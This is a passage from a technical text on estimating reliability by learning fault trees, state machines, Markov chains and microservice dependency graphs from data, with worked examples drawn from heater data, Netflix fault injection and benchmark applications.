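The two pumps of the water supply each fail on 1% of demands. The supply would be expected to fail 199 times in 10,000 demands if the pumps were in series, and once if they were redundant. Pumps in series would have only about a 5% chance of completing 150 demands without a failure, so a morning of testing can rule out that layout.

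The same method can expose a missing part. With only its three known parts, the water supply should fail an average of 1.1 times in 1,000 demands, and the forgotten relay raises that to 6.1. If the engineer rejects the three-part layout after four or more failures in 1,000 demands, the chance of rejecting it is about 3% when the layout is correct and about 86% when it omits the relay.

If the parts' failure probabilities are themselves uncertain, a likelihood-ratio test allows for that. The analyst fits all the part and system data twice, once with the system's failure probability fixed by the layout and once with it free. If the layout is right and the counts aren't too small, then

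$$2\,(\ln L_{\text{free}} - \ln L_{\text{layout}})$$

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, where $L$ is the probability of the data under each fit.

The prediction assumes that the inferred layout is correct and that the parts fail independently, so a count of system failures that disagrees with it doesn't show which assumption is wrong. A common cause behind half of all pump failures would add about as many system failures as the missing relay. To tell the two apart, the engineer needs to know what the parts were doing when the system failed.

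### Fault trees learned from tables

Many machines now record the state of their parts, producing a table in which each row is one observation of the whole system and each column shows whether some event occurred, such as "pump B failed" or "no water". *LIFT* (Nauta, Bucur and Stoelinga, 2018) presents an algorithm that turns such a table into a fault tree. It looks for combinations of events that account for the system failure when joined by an AND or an OR gate, then repeats the search for each of those events.

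Two events can occur together without one causing the other, so the algorithm applies the Mantel-Haenszel test, a method from medical statistics. The test splits the records into groups that are alike in other respects and asks whether the two events still coincide too often within the groups. If group $g$ has $n_g$ records, with $b_g$ failures of pump B, $c_g$ failures of pump C and $m_g$ failures of both, the excess is

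$$\sum_g \left( m_g - \frac{b_g c_g}{n_g} \right) ,$$

and the test compares its square with what chance would produce.

The earlier example of heavy demands shows why the grouping matters. In 100,000 demands, the log will contain about 32 joint failures of the pumps, where independence would give 10, so without grouping, one pump seems to make the other fail. If the pumps fail independently within each group, the expected number of joint failures is 2.25 in the 90,000 ordinary demands and 30.25 in the 10,000 heavy ones, which together account for all 32. If the table has no column for heavy demands, the test can't group them separately, and the false link between the pumps remains.

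Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga (2019), in *Fault Trees from Data*, point out two limitations of LIFT. The table must contain every intermediate event in the tree, such as "both pumps down", and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the number of events. Their own method needs data only on the basic events and the system failure, and it uses an evolutionary search. It starts with two trees, one with all the basic events under a single AND gate and the other with them under a single OR gate. Seven random operations then change the trees, for instance by adding a gate, turning an AND into an OR, moving an event or swapping branches between two trees. After each round, the program keeps the trees that correctly predict the system's state in the most records.

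On 100 randomly generated trees with 6 to 15 basic events, the search was reasonably accurate and did better than LIFT. When experts supplied the top two layers of the tree, accuracy rose above 95% and the search ran up to ten times faster. Errors in as few as 5% of the records lowered the accuracy. Linard and colleagues also applied the search to 9,000 records of an industrial nozzle with eight possible causes of failure. The best tree classified 99.7% of the records correctly, and specialists approved it.

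A score like 99.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the nozzle failed. In the water supply, a tree that never predicts a failure is right on 99.89% of demands. A tree that contains only the controller is right on 99.99%, although it misses one failure in eleven and leaves out the redundancy. When failures are rare, getting the rare combinations right adds almost nothing to the share of correct records, so a program that maximises that share can easily get them wrong, even though the reliability estimate for a redundant system depends on them.

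Repeated runs can also return different trees for the same table. Often the difference is harmless because the trees express the same rule. For example, "A, or both B and C" is equivalent to "A or B, and also A or C", so the minimal cut sets and the failure probability are identical. But two trees can agree on every record and disagree about combinations of failures that never occurred in the data, so they can give different failure probabilities. Researchers who look for circuits in language models face a similar lack of uniqueness.

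*Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that gets more consistent results by scoring trees simultaneously on their errors on the records, their size, and how well their minimal cut sets match those in the data. To find the minimal cut sets in the data, the program lists every combination of part failures that brought the system down, keeps the smallest, deletes all other combinations that include it, and repeats. The method recovered suitable trees in six cases from the literature.

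To do so, it needed an error-free table containing every possible combination of part failures. For a container seal with seven basic events, Jimenez-Roa and colleagues simulated 250,000 records in which each event occurred half the time, so each of the 128 combinations appeared about 2,000 times. Three of the seal's four minimal cut sets contain four events. If each event occurred on 1% of occasions, as in a fairly unreliable machine, a record with exactly the four failures in one of these sets would turn up about once in 100 million. A complete table also leaves little to infer, because it already gives the structure function line by line. The algorithm contributes by compressing the table into a tree that people can read.

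Even the correct tree doesn't always give a better failure estimate than a plain count. Suppose a log of the water supply covers 10,000 demands and a program has found the correct tree. The log will contain about 11 system failures, so a count has a typical chance error of 30%. An estimate from the tree and the parts' failure rates has an error of 29%. The errors are close because most of the system's failures are failures of the controller, and both methods count those.

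For the two pumps alone, the tree gives a far better estimate than counting joint failures. The log will contain about one joint failure, which makes the count nearly useless, but multiplying the two pumps' failure rates gives a figure with an error of about 14%. This advantage depends on the pumps failing independently. If a tenth of the pump failures have a common cause, the product is too low by a factor of about eleven, and the count is the better estimate.

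### Five years of heating boilers

Verkuil, Budde and Bucur (2022), in *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data*, applied a modified version of LIFT to domestic heaters in the Netherlands. The manufacturer, Intergas, collected data from its customers' heaters every day between 2015 and 2020. The data cover 31 million heater-days, each with readings from 27 sensors and records of 11 kinds of failure that the heater diagnoses itself, such as a missing flame signal or low water pressure.

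A fault tree needs events that either happen or don't, and a sensor gives a number. The program therefore looked for the threshold on each sensor that best separates days with a given failure from normal days. It measured the quality of a threshold by the information gain,

$$G = E(D) - \frac{|D_{\le}|}{|D|}\,E(D_{\le}) - \frac{|D_{>}|}{|D|}\,E(D_{>}) .$$

Here $D$ is the set of days, $D_{\le}$ and $D_{>}$ are the days on either side of the threshold, and $E$ is the entropy. Entropy is 1 for an even mixture of failure days and normal days and 0 for a set with only one kind of day. With equal numbers of both, a perfect threshold has a gain of 1 and a useless one has a gain of 0. For the warning about cold supply water, the best threshold on the day's lowest return-water temperature was 21 °C, with a gain of 0.60.

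Verkuil and colleagues paired each failure day with the same heater's most recent normal day, to get equal numbers of each. The program then built the tree from the top down. At each step it tried every gate with up to three inputs and kept the one whose output agreed best with the event above it. It measured agreement by the phi coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. A tree's score is the phi coefficient of its top gate.

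There were 44 trees, one for each combination of failure type and daily statistic (minimum, maximum, average or range). The best trees for the two water-temperature warnings scored 0.96. For most other failures the best score was between 0.21 and 0.35, and for one, a sensor fault at the self-check, the program found no significant tree. If errors are equally common on failure days and normal days, a score of 0.96 means that the gate and the warning agree on 98% of days, and a score of 0.35 means they agree on about 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

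The high scores are weak evidence that the trees describe causes. The heater issues the supply-water warning when the supply-water sensor reads 0 °C, and the main event in the best tree for that warning is a supply-water reading at or below 0 °C, so the program had rediscovered the alarm's definition. That is a fair test of the method, but it reveals little about why the water was cold. Another tree for the same warning scored 0.95 without using the supply-water sensor. It relied on implausible readings from two other temperature sensors, often 327.67 °C, the largest number their registers can hold. Such readings might be an early sign of trouble, but they don't explain how the water got cold.

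A tree's low score is also poor evidence that the sensors have nothing to do with a failure. One of the heater's warnings is for water pressure below 0.49 bar, and pressure is one of the 27 sensors, yet the best tree for that warning scored no more than 0.35.

Specialists at Intergas confirmed that the trees contained meaningful relationships. For failures they already understood, they also confirmed that the trees included the important variables. These findings support the choice of variables more strongly than the choice of gates, which determine whether parts count as series or redundant.

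The trees can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because each failure day was paired with a normal day, so half the records are failures. The rate can be counted from the full data, which contain 52,489 days with a low-pressure warning, or about one heater-day in 590. Suppose a gate is true on 68% of warning days and 32% of normal days. When the gate is true in the paired table, there is a warning 68% of the time. Across the whole fleet, that figure would be about 0.4% if the paired normal days were typical, but they may not be, since each is the last normal day before a failure. Verkuil and colleagues therefore warn that the probabilities in their trees apply only to the paired table.

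They state several other limits. The trees show correlations, and causes are hard to infer from the records because nobody intervened in how the heaters ran. The gates ignore the order of events. The greedy search takes the best gate at each step and never revisits that choice, so it may miss a better tree. Each sensor has a single threshold and appears at most once in a tree. Some of the weaker trees may only describe noise.

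### Adding time and repairs

Time-stamped records can remove some of the ambiguity. De Fazio, Depaire and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring failure processes via causality analysis*, build what they call predictive fault trees from event logs with times. An event $a$ can count as a possible cause of a failure $f$ only if it came first. The program then compares $a$ with each other possible cause $x$ and averages the difference

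$$P(f \mid a \text{ and } x) - P(f \mid x \text{ without } a) .$$

If $a$ makes no difference once $x$ has happened, $a$ is probably not a cause. The trees can also represent a backup that starts when the main unit stops, which ordinary AND and OR gates can't. De Fazio and colleagues tested the method on simulated logs.

The comparison cannot be made if $x$ never occurs without $a$, because there are then no data for estimating the second probability. The order of failures can also mislead. If a power surge stops pump B at once and pump C a minute later, the log looks the same as if the loss of B had overloaded C.

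*Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) examines when passive records can replace experiments, using chain reactions in which each part triggers others. If every part sometimes fails by itself, its failures have the same downstream effects as blocking it on purpose, and enough records reveal the structure. If some parts never fail, the structure can remain ambiguous no matter how much data there is. This is awkward for reliability work because the records contain the least information about the most reliable parts. The method also assumes that each part has at most one direct trigger, which excludes a tank that either of two pumps can fill.

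Maintenance records already contain some experiments, because every repair deliberately changes the machine. *Bayesian Learning of Causal Relationships for System Reliability* (Yu, Smith and Nichols, 2020) draws on a large electricity distribution company's logs, which contain engineers' descriptions of what they found and did. A repair that removes the root cause leaves the part as good as new, but one that removes only a symptom leaves a fault that will lead to another failure. In a simulation with 5,000 records, a model that accounted for repairs misgrouped the steps that lead to failure less often than one that ignored repairs, with an average error of 0.31 compared with about 0.43. Its error in the average time between steps was also lower, at 0.28 compared with 0.32. The simulation gave the model a perfect description of each repair, so these gains are close to the most that real logs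 could provide.

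## Software whose states are learned from its inputs and outputs

An ordinary fault tree does not represent the order of events. This is a serious limitation for software because a program's response to an input often depends on earlier inputs. A card reader that has just received three wrong PINs rejects the right one, although nothing in it has broken. To predict how a program will behave, an engineer needs to know its states and which inputs lead from one state to another. Engineers usually write this down as a Mealy machine, in which each input in each state produces a fixed output and leads to a fixed next state.

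### Learning the machine

A tester who can restart a program and choose its inputs can learn such a machine without seeing the code. Dana Angluin published the classic method, now called active automata learning, in 1987. The algorithm keeps a table. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs sent after a restart, each column stands for a sequence sent after that, and each cell holds the resulting output. The algorithm treats rows with identical entries as the same state.

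The table must pass two checks before the algorithm can build a machine from it. Adding one more input to any row must lead to a row already in the table, and rows with the same entries must still match after the same extra input. If either check fails, the algorithm adds a row or a column and sends more queries.

Suppose the card reader locks for good after three wrong PINs in a row, and the table starts with a single column, "right PIN". The reader opens after a restart, and it opens after one wrong PIN, so the two rows match. The first learned machine has one state and always opens for the right PIN. The tester then compares this machine with the reader on other sequences. Sooner or later one of them contains three wrong PINs followed by the right one, and the reader refuses where the machine predicts that it opens. In a common variant of the method, the endings of this counterexample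 become new columns:

| Entered so far | Right | Wrong, right | Wrong, wrong, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | opens | opens | opens |
| 1 wrong | opens | opens | refuses |
| 2 wrong | opens | refuses | refuses |
| 3 wrong | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The four rows all differ, so the new machine has four states, and it is correct.

The tester can't know that the four-state machine is correct, however. Suppose a fault makes the reader open after twenty wrong PINs in a row. The machine gives the same outputs as the faulty reader on every shorter test. If the tests are random and half of the entries are wrong PINs, a sequence of twenty entries triggers the fault about once in a million tries. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) state in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* that nobody can be sure a learned model is correct without a strong and usually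 unrealistic assumption, such as a limit on the number of states.

With such a limit, a finite set of tests is enough. The tester tries every sequence of inputs from each known state, up to a length that depends on how many states could still be missing, and checks which state the program reaches. The number of sequences grows quickly with their length. A program that accepts 200 different inputs has 40,000 sequences of two inputs and 8 million of three.

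The method also assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that it always responds the same way to the same sequence of inputs. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) proves that tests of inputs and outputs can refute this assumption but never verify it, because observing one response doesn't rule out a different one next time.

### Finding bugs before the machine is complete

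Black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999, uses learned machines even while they are still wrong. It needs a specification, such as "the server never opens a session before the user has logged in". Each time the learning algorithm produces a machine, a program called a model checker searches it for a sequence of inputs that violates the specification. If the model checker finds one, the tester runs it on the real system. If the system also violates the specification, the tester has confirmed a bug. Otherwise, the sequence is a counterexample that the learning algorithm uses to improve the machine. If the model checker finds no violation, the tester looks for differences between the machine and the system in the usual way.

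Most people who combine learning with model checking run the model checker only on the final machine. Pellen and colleagues measured how much time this wastes. Their benchmarks were 77 models that earlier researchers had learned from Bluetooth devices, programs for secure remote login (SSH) and encrypted communication (DTLS), and controllers from ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The models ranged from 3 states to thousands. Pellen and colleagues simulated each model, treated it as the unknown system, and repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

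In the experiments where the full model could be learned, checking every intermediate machine found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries that full learning needed. It used 27.2% of the queries that full learning spent on building the machine and 1.9% of those spent on testing it, so most of the saving came from avoiding the long search for the last few differences between the machine and the system. The saving would probably be larger in practice, because in most of the experiments full learning stopped as soon as the machine matched the simulated system, and a tester of real software wouldn't know when that had happened.

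For the largest systems, Pellen and colleagues capped the number of steps and still found 94% of the violations in the ASML set. One of these controllers has 3,966 states, and partial machines averaging 29 states exposed all five of its violations.

They also compared black-box checking with tests derived from the specification alone, on 27 known violations. Black-box checking found all 27 in every repetition, using an average of 260 queries. They allowed the other method ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed, and it found 19 of the violations at least once and only 7 in every repetition.

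A bug found this way is certainly real, even if the learned machine is poor, because the tester has reproduced it on the system itself. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because its value depends on how well the machine matches the system. Neither result shows how often the system fails in use. A violation that requires twelve particular inputs in a row might occur every day or never, depending on the operational profile.

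### Markov chains from merged histories

If the inputs are random, or the system itself behaves randomly, a Markov chain is a suitable model. It consists of a set of states, and the probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current one.

Calculating a failure probability from a chain is called probabilistic model checking. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, survey how its methods and uses have grown over the past 25 years. Let $x_s$ be the probability of eventually failing from state $s$. It is 1 in the failure state, 0 in the success state, and otherwise

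$$x_s = \sum_t P(s,t)\,x_t ,$$

where $P(s,t)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $t$. For example, suppose that each time a program sends a message, it delivers it with probability 0.98, loses the connection for good with probability 0.001, and otherwise tries again. Then $x = 0.001 + 0.019x$, so the program eventually loses the connection on about 0.00102 of messages.

A program that learns a chain from a log first arranges the recorded runs in a tree. Runs that begin with the same events share a branch until they diverge. Each node represents one history and stores the number of runs that reached it. If 1,000 runs reached a node and 10 of them failed next, the estimated probability of failure at that node is 0.01.

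The tree only describes the runs in the log. To generalise, the program merges histories that seem to have the same future. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, use a typical rule. Two histories are candidates if they end in the same observation. If an event followed the first history $f_1$ times out of $n_1$ and the second $f_2$ times out of $n_2$, the histories pass the test when

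$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln\tfrac{2}{\varepsilon}} .$$

Two histories must pass the test for every event that can come next, and so must the longer histories that extend them. If they all pass, the program merges the two and pools their counts. A smaller $\varepsilon$ allows more merging. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a history seen 10,000 times and one seen 100 times can differ by 15 percentage points in how often an event comes next and still merge. A history with no data counts as compatible with any other.

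Mao and colleagues show that the learned model converges to the true one as the amount of data grows, provided the method can represent the true system. The guarantee does not specify how much data is enough.

### Learned chains against plain sampling

Statistical model checking estimates the same probabilities without a chain by counting outcomes over many runs, much as a tester of reactor software counts failures. Legay and Delahaye (2010) point out in *Statistical Model Checking* that this requires only that the system can be run.

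The tester can save runs by deciding after each one whether to stop. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a system fails on 1% of runs or on 0.1%, and accepts a 1% chance of error either way. Each failure makes the higher rate ten times as likely relative to the lower one, and each success makes it about 0.9% less likely. The tester stops when this relative likelihood rises above about 99 or falls below about 1/99. For example, the tester would choose the lower rate after 508 runs without a failure, or the higher rate after three failures within about 250 runs.

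Properties with no time limit, such as "the system never fails", are hard to check by sampling because every run has to end. With a chain, they can be checked using the equation for $x_s$, but checking them from samples requires some extra knowledge of the system. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses a lower limit on the probability of any transition that exists, which plays a similar role to the limit on the number of states. If every transition has a probability of at least 0.01, one that hasn't occurred in 1,000 visits to a state almost certainly doesn't exist.

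For questions that both methods can answer, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, gave them equal time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Their test systems were randomly generated chains and six standard examples, including protocols for resending lost pieces of a file, signing contracts, electing a leader among computers and sending messages anonymously. The true probabilities were known, so they could measure the relative error

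$$\frac{|P_{\text{estimated}}-P_{\text{true}}|}{P_{\text{true}}} .$$

Wang and colleagues tested an established merging algorithm and one of their own. The established algorithm chooses $\varepsilon$ using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra states. Its search relies on the score having a single peak, but they found that the score often fluctuates. Their own algorithm uses an evolutionary search over ways of merging the histories and was usually faster and more accurate.

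Plain sampling was significantly more accurate than either. Learning worked well on systems with few states, such as eight-state random chains, but its estimates could be far off on larger systems. Sometimes the error fluctuated as data accumulated, so an engineer would be unsure which estimate to trust.

The leader-election protocol shows one way learning goes wrong. The true probability of electing a leader within a given number of rounds rises in jumps. The learned chains gave a smooth curve that was badly off at three, four and five rounds, while sampling matched the true values. Merging presumably caused the error by averaging over rounds that differ.

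Both methods failed on the file-transfer protocol. The events were so rare that they were unlikely to appear in any recorded run, so the learned chains assigned them a probability of zero, a relative error of 100%. Sampling didn't help either. A learned chain can combine logged events in new ways, but it can't produce a kind of event that isn't in the log.

For the contract-signing protocol, the learning algorithms had to track dozens of whole-number variables and ran for days. After Wang and colleagues simplified the recorded runs by hand, learning took seconds, but they had no general method for choosing the simplification.

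Learning is more attractive when nobody can restart the system thousands of times. Wang and colleagues learned models of three sensors in a water-treatment plant from one long recording, and tested them on 7,000 readings from another day. The models gave the observed readings an average probability of 0.97 to 0.99 per reading. The readings change slowly, so the next one is usually easy to guess from the current one, which makes these probabilities less impressive. Accuracy on ordinary readings is also poor evidence about rare failures, as it was for fault trees.

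They also learned models of simulated gene networks. For a network with 1,024 states, they reported a typical error of about 0.0002 in each state's long-run probability. The average state has a probability of only about 0.001, so this error is too large for estimating the probability of a rare state.

### Three failed attempts in a row

Merging is most valuable when a rare failure consists of several common events. Suppose a program makes up to three attempts at each request, and the request fails only if all three fail. In a log of 10,000 requests, the first attempt failed 100 times, the second failed once, and the only third attempt succeeded. No request failed, so counting failed requests shows with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 0.0003.

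The log records the word "attempt" before each try, so the three histories end in the same observation and the learning algorithm can merge them. Merging gives 101 failures in 10,101 attempts, or 1 in 100. The learned chain therefore predicts that three attempts in a row fail with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million. If the three attempts are alike, the chance error of this estimate is about 30%. Simply counting the requests in which all three attempts fail would take about 11 million requests to be as accurate, more than a thousand times as many as the log contains.

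Suppose the server blocks half of the clients that come back for a third attempt, because it misclassifies them as attackers. The true failure probability is $0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.5$, or one in 20,000, which is fifty times the estimate. Even so, 10,000 requests have a 61% chance of containing no failure. The merging rule wouldn't detect the problem. With only one record of a third attempt, the gap it allows is larger than 1, so the histories would pass whether that attempt succeeded or failed.

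More data eventually reveals the difference, but counting failures reveals it at least as soon. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the rule needs about eight third attempts to separate a failure rate of one half from one of 1 in 100. That takes about 80,000 requests, and by then about four requests will have failed. Smaller differences take more requests to detect. If the third attempt fails one time in ten, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate, and the rule needs about 2.3 million requests to detect this. A plain count would have recorded about 23 failures by then.

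Mao and colleagues met a similar problem in a simulated slot machine. The middle reel had two kinds of bar symbol that looked identical but went with different odds on the other reels, and the learned models had no separate states for them. The models still gave good approximations of the overall chances of winning each prize, but they could be badly wrong about what would happen after a particular history. In two positions with two bars already showing, the best chance of getting a third on the next spin was 0.30, while the learned models gave values between 0.03 and 0.09.

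Testers can guard against errors in a learned model by checking its prediction against the real system. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) extends black-box checking in this way. Its method learns a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain whose probabilities also depend on chosen inputs. A model checker calculates which inputs make a given event, such as a crash, most likely. The tester then runs the real system 5,000 times with those inputs and compares how often the event occurs with the prediction. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the tester looks for the shortest history after which the model's probabilities are wrong and uses it to improve the model.

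The estimates were close to the true values. For a simulated internet server with a small chance of crashing, the highest possible probability of a crash within a set number of steps was 0.771, and the method's average estimate was 0.768. But Shijubo and colleagues obtained these estimates by counting outcomes in 5,000 runs, and used the learned model only to find the inputs that provoke a crash.

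None of the events they studied was rare, since the least likely had a probability of 0.08. The same check would be of little use for the retrying program. If the program fails once in 20,000 requests, there is a 78% chance that 5,000 requests contain no failures, and the wrong estimate of one in a million also predicts none.

Testing the doubtful step directly is much more efficient. An engineer who can make the first two attempts fail on purpose can observe the third attempt twenty times in a few minutes. About ten of these will fail if the server blocks half of all third attempts, compared with 0.2 on average if the third attempt fails only as often as the others. If none fails, the engineer can be 95% confident that the third attempt fails less than 14% of the time. These trials are informative only if the server responds to forced failures as it does to natural ones.

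Whether a learned chain is better than a count therefore depends on where its data come from. For each step towards failure, the engineer should check how many observations came from systems that had reached that step in the same way. If every step has many, the chain combines real evidence about each one and can estimate failures that are too rare to count. If a step has almost none, its probability comes from the merging assumption. That assumption can still be reasonable if there is evidence for it outside the log, such as knowing that the program restarts completely before each attempt and picks a new server at random. In the log of 10,000 requests, the three steps have 10,000, 100 and 1 observations. Since two attempts have to fail first, the log alone supports a failure probability of roughly one in 10,000 or less, and even that figure is based on a single failed second attempt. The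 chain's estimate is 100 times lower, almost entirely because it assumes that the third attempt is like the first.

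## Online services whose dependencies are found by tracing and fault injection

A large online service can consist of hundreds of programs, or microservices, that call one another over a network. Each belongs to a small team that releases new versions on its own schedule. *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) reports that any program at Netflix could change version at any time, and that the source code was sometimes unavailable because it came from partners. Documentation of such a system quickly goes out of date, so engineers have to infer from its behaviour which programs currently depend on which.

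### What request traces record

The usual way to find an online service's dependencies is to trace requests. When a request arrives, software attaches an identifier to it, and every program that works on the request passes the identifier on with its calls. Each program also logs what it did and which call triggered it. The log entries with the same identifier form a tree of calls.

Krasnovsky (2025), in *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models*, turned call traces into a dependency graph for a demonstration online shop. The procedure draws an arrow from each calling program to the program it called, then merges duplicates across all the traces. The graph had 16 programs and between 22 and 30 arrows, depending on the run, so the sparsest graph lacked at least eight of the arrows in the fullest.

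A trace shows that a call took place, but not whether the request needed the answer. Suppose a product page calls a program that supplies ratings. If the page still loads without ratings, that program isn't a series part, but the trace of a normal request looks the same whether or not the page needs them. Traces can therefore identify candidate parts, but not the structure function.

Traces also leave out anything that normal requests don't use. At Netflix, a fallback supplied default ratings when the ratings service failed, but no trace showed the fallback before then. Tools that engineers need only to restart a broken system don't appear in traces of customers' requests. Traces also miss shared infrastructure, since two programs can run on the same machine without calling each other. Some programs log nothing, because tracing often requires changes to their source code. *Anomaly Detection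 and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) points out that diagnostic methods that build call graphs from traces assume that every service is traced.

These omissions can bias the estimate in either direction. Leaving out a fallback makes the service look less reliable than it is, while leaving out a shared machine makes it look more reliable.

### Switching services off

Fault injection fills some of these gaps. An engineer deliberately makes a program fail or respond slowly and checks whether users still get what they asked for. In terms of the structure function, the engineer sets one or more of the $x_i$ to 0 and observes $\phi$. Researchers who study neural networks do much the same when they ablate part of a model.

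Each experiment tests only one combination of failures. A service with 100 programs has 100 single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and about $10^{30}$ combinations in total. At one minute per experiment, testing the single failures takes under two hours, the pairs three and a half days and the triples 16 weeks, by which time many of the programs will have changed. Choosing pairs at random doesn't help much, because if exactly one pair brings down the service, 200 experiments have a 4% chance of including it.

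### Working backwards from a success

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein (2015), in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection*, proposed choosing which faults to inject by starting from a request that succeeded and working out which failures could have prevented its success. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, explain the reasoning: a system tolerates a fault only if it has another way to reach the same outcome, so a useful experiment disables every known way at once.

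Here is a simplified version of a case from Netflix. A request for the opening list of films goes to a front-end program, A, which reads a ready-made list from a cache, C. Let each letter stand for the failure of that program. Only a failure of A or C could have prevented this success, which gives the formula

$$A \lor C .$$

The engineer picks one of the solutions, say C, and disables the cache. If the user sees an error, the experiment has found a weakness. In this case the request succeeds anyway, and its trace reveals a fallback in which A calls a list builder, L, which calls a grouping service, G. To stop the request, a set of failures now has to break both routes:

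$$(A \lor C) \land (A \lor L \lor G) .$$

The engineer next tests the smallest solutions, which are {A}, {C, L} and {C, G}. Disabling L or G alone is unnecessary because the cache would still work. If the request succeeds in any of these experiments, it reveals another route and adds another bracket to the formula. If all three experiments cause errors, the search ends after four of the 15 possible experiments. The three sets are then the minimal cut sets, and the engineer has found them without a design document.

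The 2015 prototype worked on simulations of programs written in a special language. It found seven critical bugs in 14 fault-tolerant systems and guaranteed that the other seven systems had none in executions of limited length. Netflix could not rewrite its programs in that language or replay a user's request, so Alvaro and Netflix's engineers grouped requests that used the same set of programs and treated each new request in a group as a repeat of the previous one.

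Netflix's engineers used reports from customers' devices to judge whether requests had succeeded, because the servers sometimes returned the code for "OK" with a response that produced an error on the customer's screen. They also counted a missing report as a failure, since some of the injected faults had disabled the reporting. An experiment counted as finding a bug if more than 75% of the affected requests failed.

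The trial covered the request that starts the Netflix app, which involves dozens of services and hundreds of points where something can fail. Testing every combination of these failures would have taken about $2^{100}$ experiments. The method covered them with just under 200 and found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from streaming. Several required more than one fault at once.

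The 11 failures are well established because the engineers provoked each of them on the live system. The claim to have covered the space of possible faults is weaker, because it depends on the assumption that a route that worked once will work whenever its programs are running. To protect customers, Netflix injected faults into only a small fraction of requests. If 1% of requests lose the cache, the fallback has to handle 1% of the cache's traffic. If the whole cache failed, the fallback would suddenly have to handle a hundred times as much and might collapse.

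The method also does not estimate how often the service fails. Alvaro and colleagues did not rank the sets of failures by likelihood, leaving that to future work. Suppose the list builder and the cache are each down 0.1% of the time. Both are down together for about 30 seconds a year if they fail independently, but for about 53 minutes a year if a tenth of their downtime has a common cause.

### From a dependency graph to an availability figure

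In *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation*, Krasnovsky and Zorkin (2025) used traces to predict the reliability of a small social network that researchers use as a benchmark. They listed the programs each type of request needs, extracted the dependency graph from the traces and simulated millions of random failures. A simulated request succeeded if all the programs on its list were running and the graph still connected them to the entry point. To test the prediction, they stopped 30% of the real programs at random and measured the share of requests that succeeded.

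With one copy of each program, the simulation predicted 0.161 and the observed value was 0.186. When five of the programs had three copies each, both values were 0.305.

The traces contributed very little to this success. The simulated system has 12 programs, and 30% of 12 rounds to four. Reading one's own feed needs four particular programs and makes up 60% of requests. Reading another user's posts needs three and makes up 30%. Writing a post needs at least nine, so it can't succeed when four are down. The expected share of successes is therefore

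$$0.6 \times \frac{\binom{8}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}} + 0.3 \times \frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}} = 0.161 ,$$

which is the predicted figure, without any graph. For the version with extra copies, the same kind of calculation gives 0.306. The handwritten lists already include every program along the way, so the graph has almost nothing to add.

The same is true of the online shop. Krasnovsky stopped between 10% and 90% of its programs at random and compared the share of successful requests with the simulation:

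| Share of programs stopped | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.781 | 0.683 |
| 30% | 0.610 | 0.557 |
| 50% | 0.356 | 0.360 |
| 70% | 0.251 | 0.289 |
| 90% | 0.050 | 0.172 |

Besides the entry point, three of the four request types need one program each, and checkout needs four. With 2 of the 15 programs stopped, the first three succeed with probability 13/15 and checkout with probability 0.524, for an average of 0.781. The other four predictions are calculated the same way.

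The first row is the closest to ordinary operation. There the model predicted that 22% of requests would fail, but 32% did. One program missing from each list could explain this gap, but not the result for 30%. If each of the three simple request types needed one more program, the predicted success rate would drop to 0.688 in the first row, close to the observed value, but to 0.453 for 30%, far below the observed 0.557. Krasnovsky suggests that the model's errors come from mechanisms it omits, such as retries and programs that are only partly broken.

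Krasnovsky (2026), in *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing*, examined how to model applications that are not set up for tracing. In a survey the paper cites, six of ten companies needed hours or days to add tracing to a single component. Krasnovsky instead tried eBPF, a Linux feature that lets monitoring software observe programs from inside the operating system without changes to their code. With ordinary tracing switched off, one eBPF tool supplied enough information to model all seven operations in two of the three test applications, but none in the third. Two other tools did not supply enough to model any operation in any of the applications.

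Krasnovsky tested the seven models three times each, with one service running in two copies. In 17 of the 21 tests the forecast matched the observed success rate exactly, and the largest difference was 4.2 percentage points. Krasnovsky points out that here too, every forecast equalled a direct calculation that needed no discovered graph. The graph can still help check a handwritten list against actual calls.

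The largest difference came from a failure of redundancy. The model assumed that checkout would work as long as either copy of the product catalogue was running. In one of the three repetitions, 135 of 800 checkouts failed while only the first copy was running, for reasons that can't be determined from the records. Those failures were 5.6% of the checkouts in that state across all three repetitions. The error looked small in the test's average, which gave much of its weight to other states. Suppose each copy is down 1% of the time, independently. The model then predicts that 1 checkout in 10,000 fails. If 5.6% of checkouts also fail when only the first copy is running, the figure is 6.6 in 10,000.

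All three studies compared their predictions with failures that the researchers had injected, so they tested the structure but not the failure rates. The failures also followed artificial patterns, which real outages may not follow. The first two studies stopped programs at random, and the third switched off one copy of a service, the other copy, both or neither, each for a fixed share of the requests.

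### The AWS outage of October 2025

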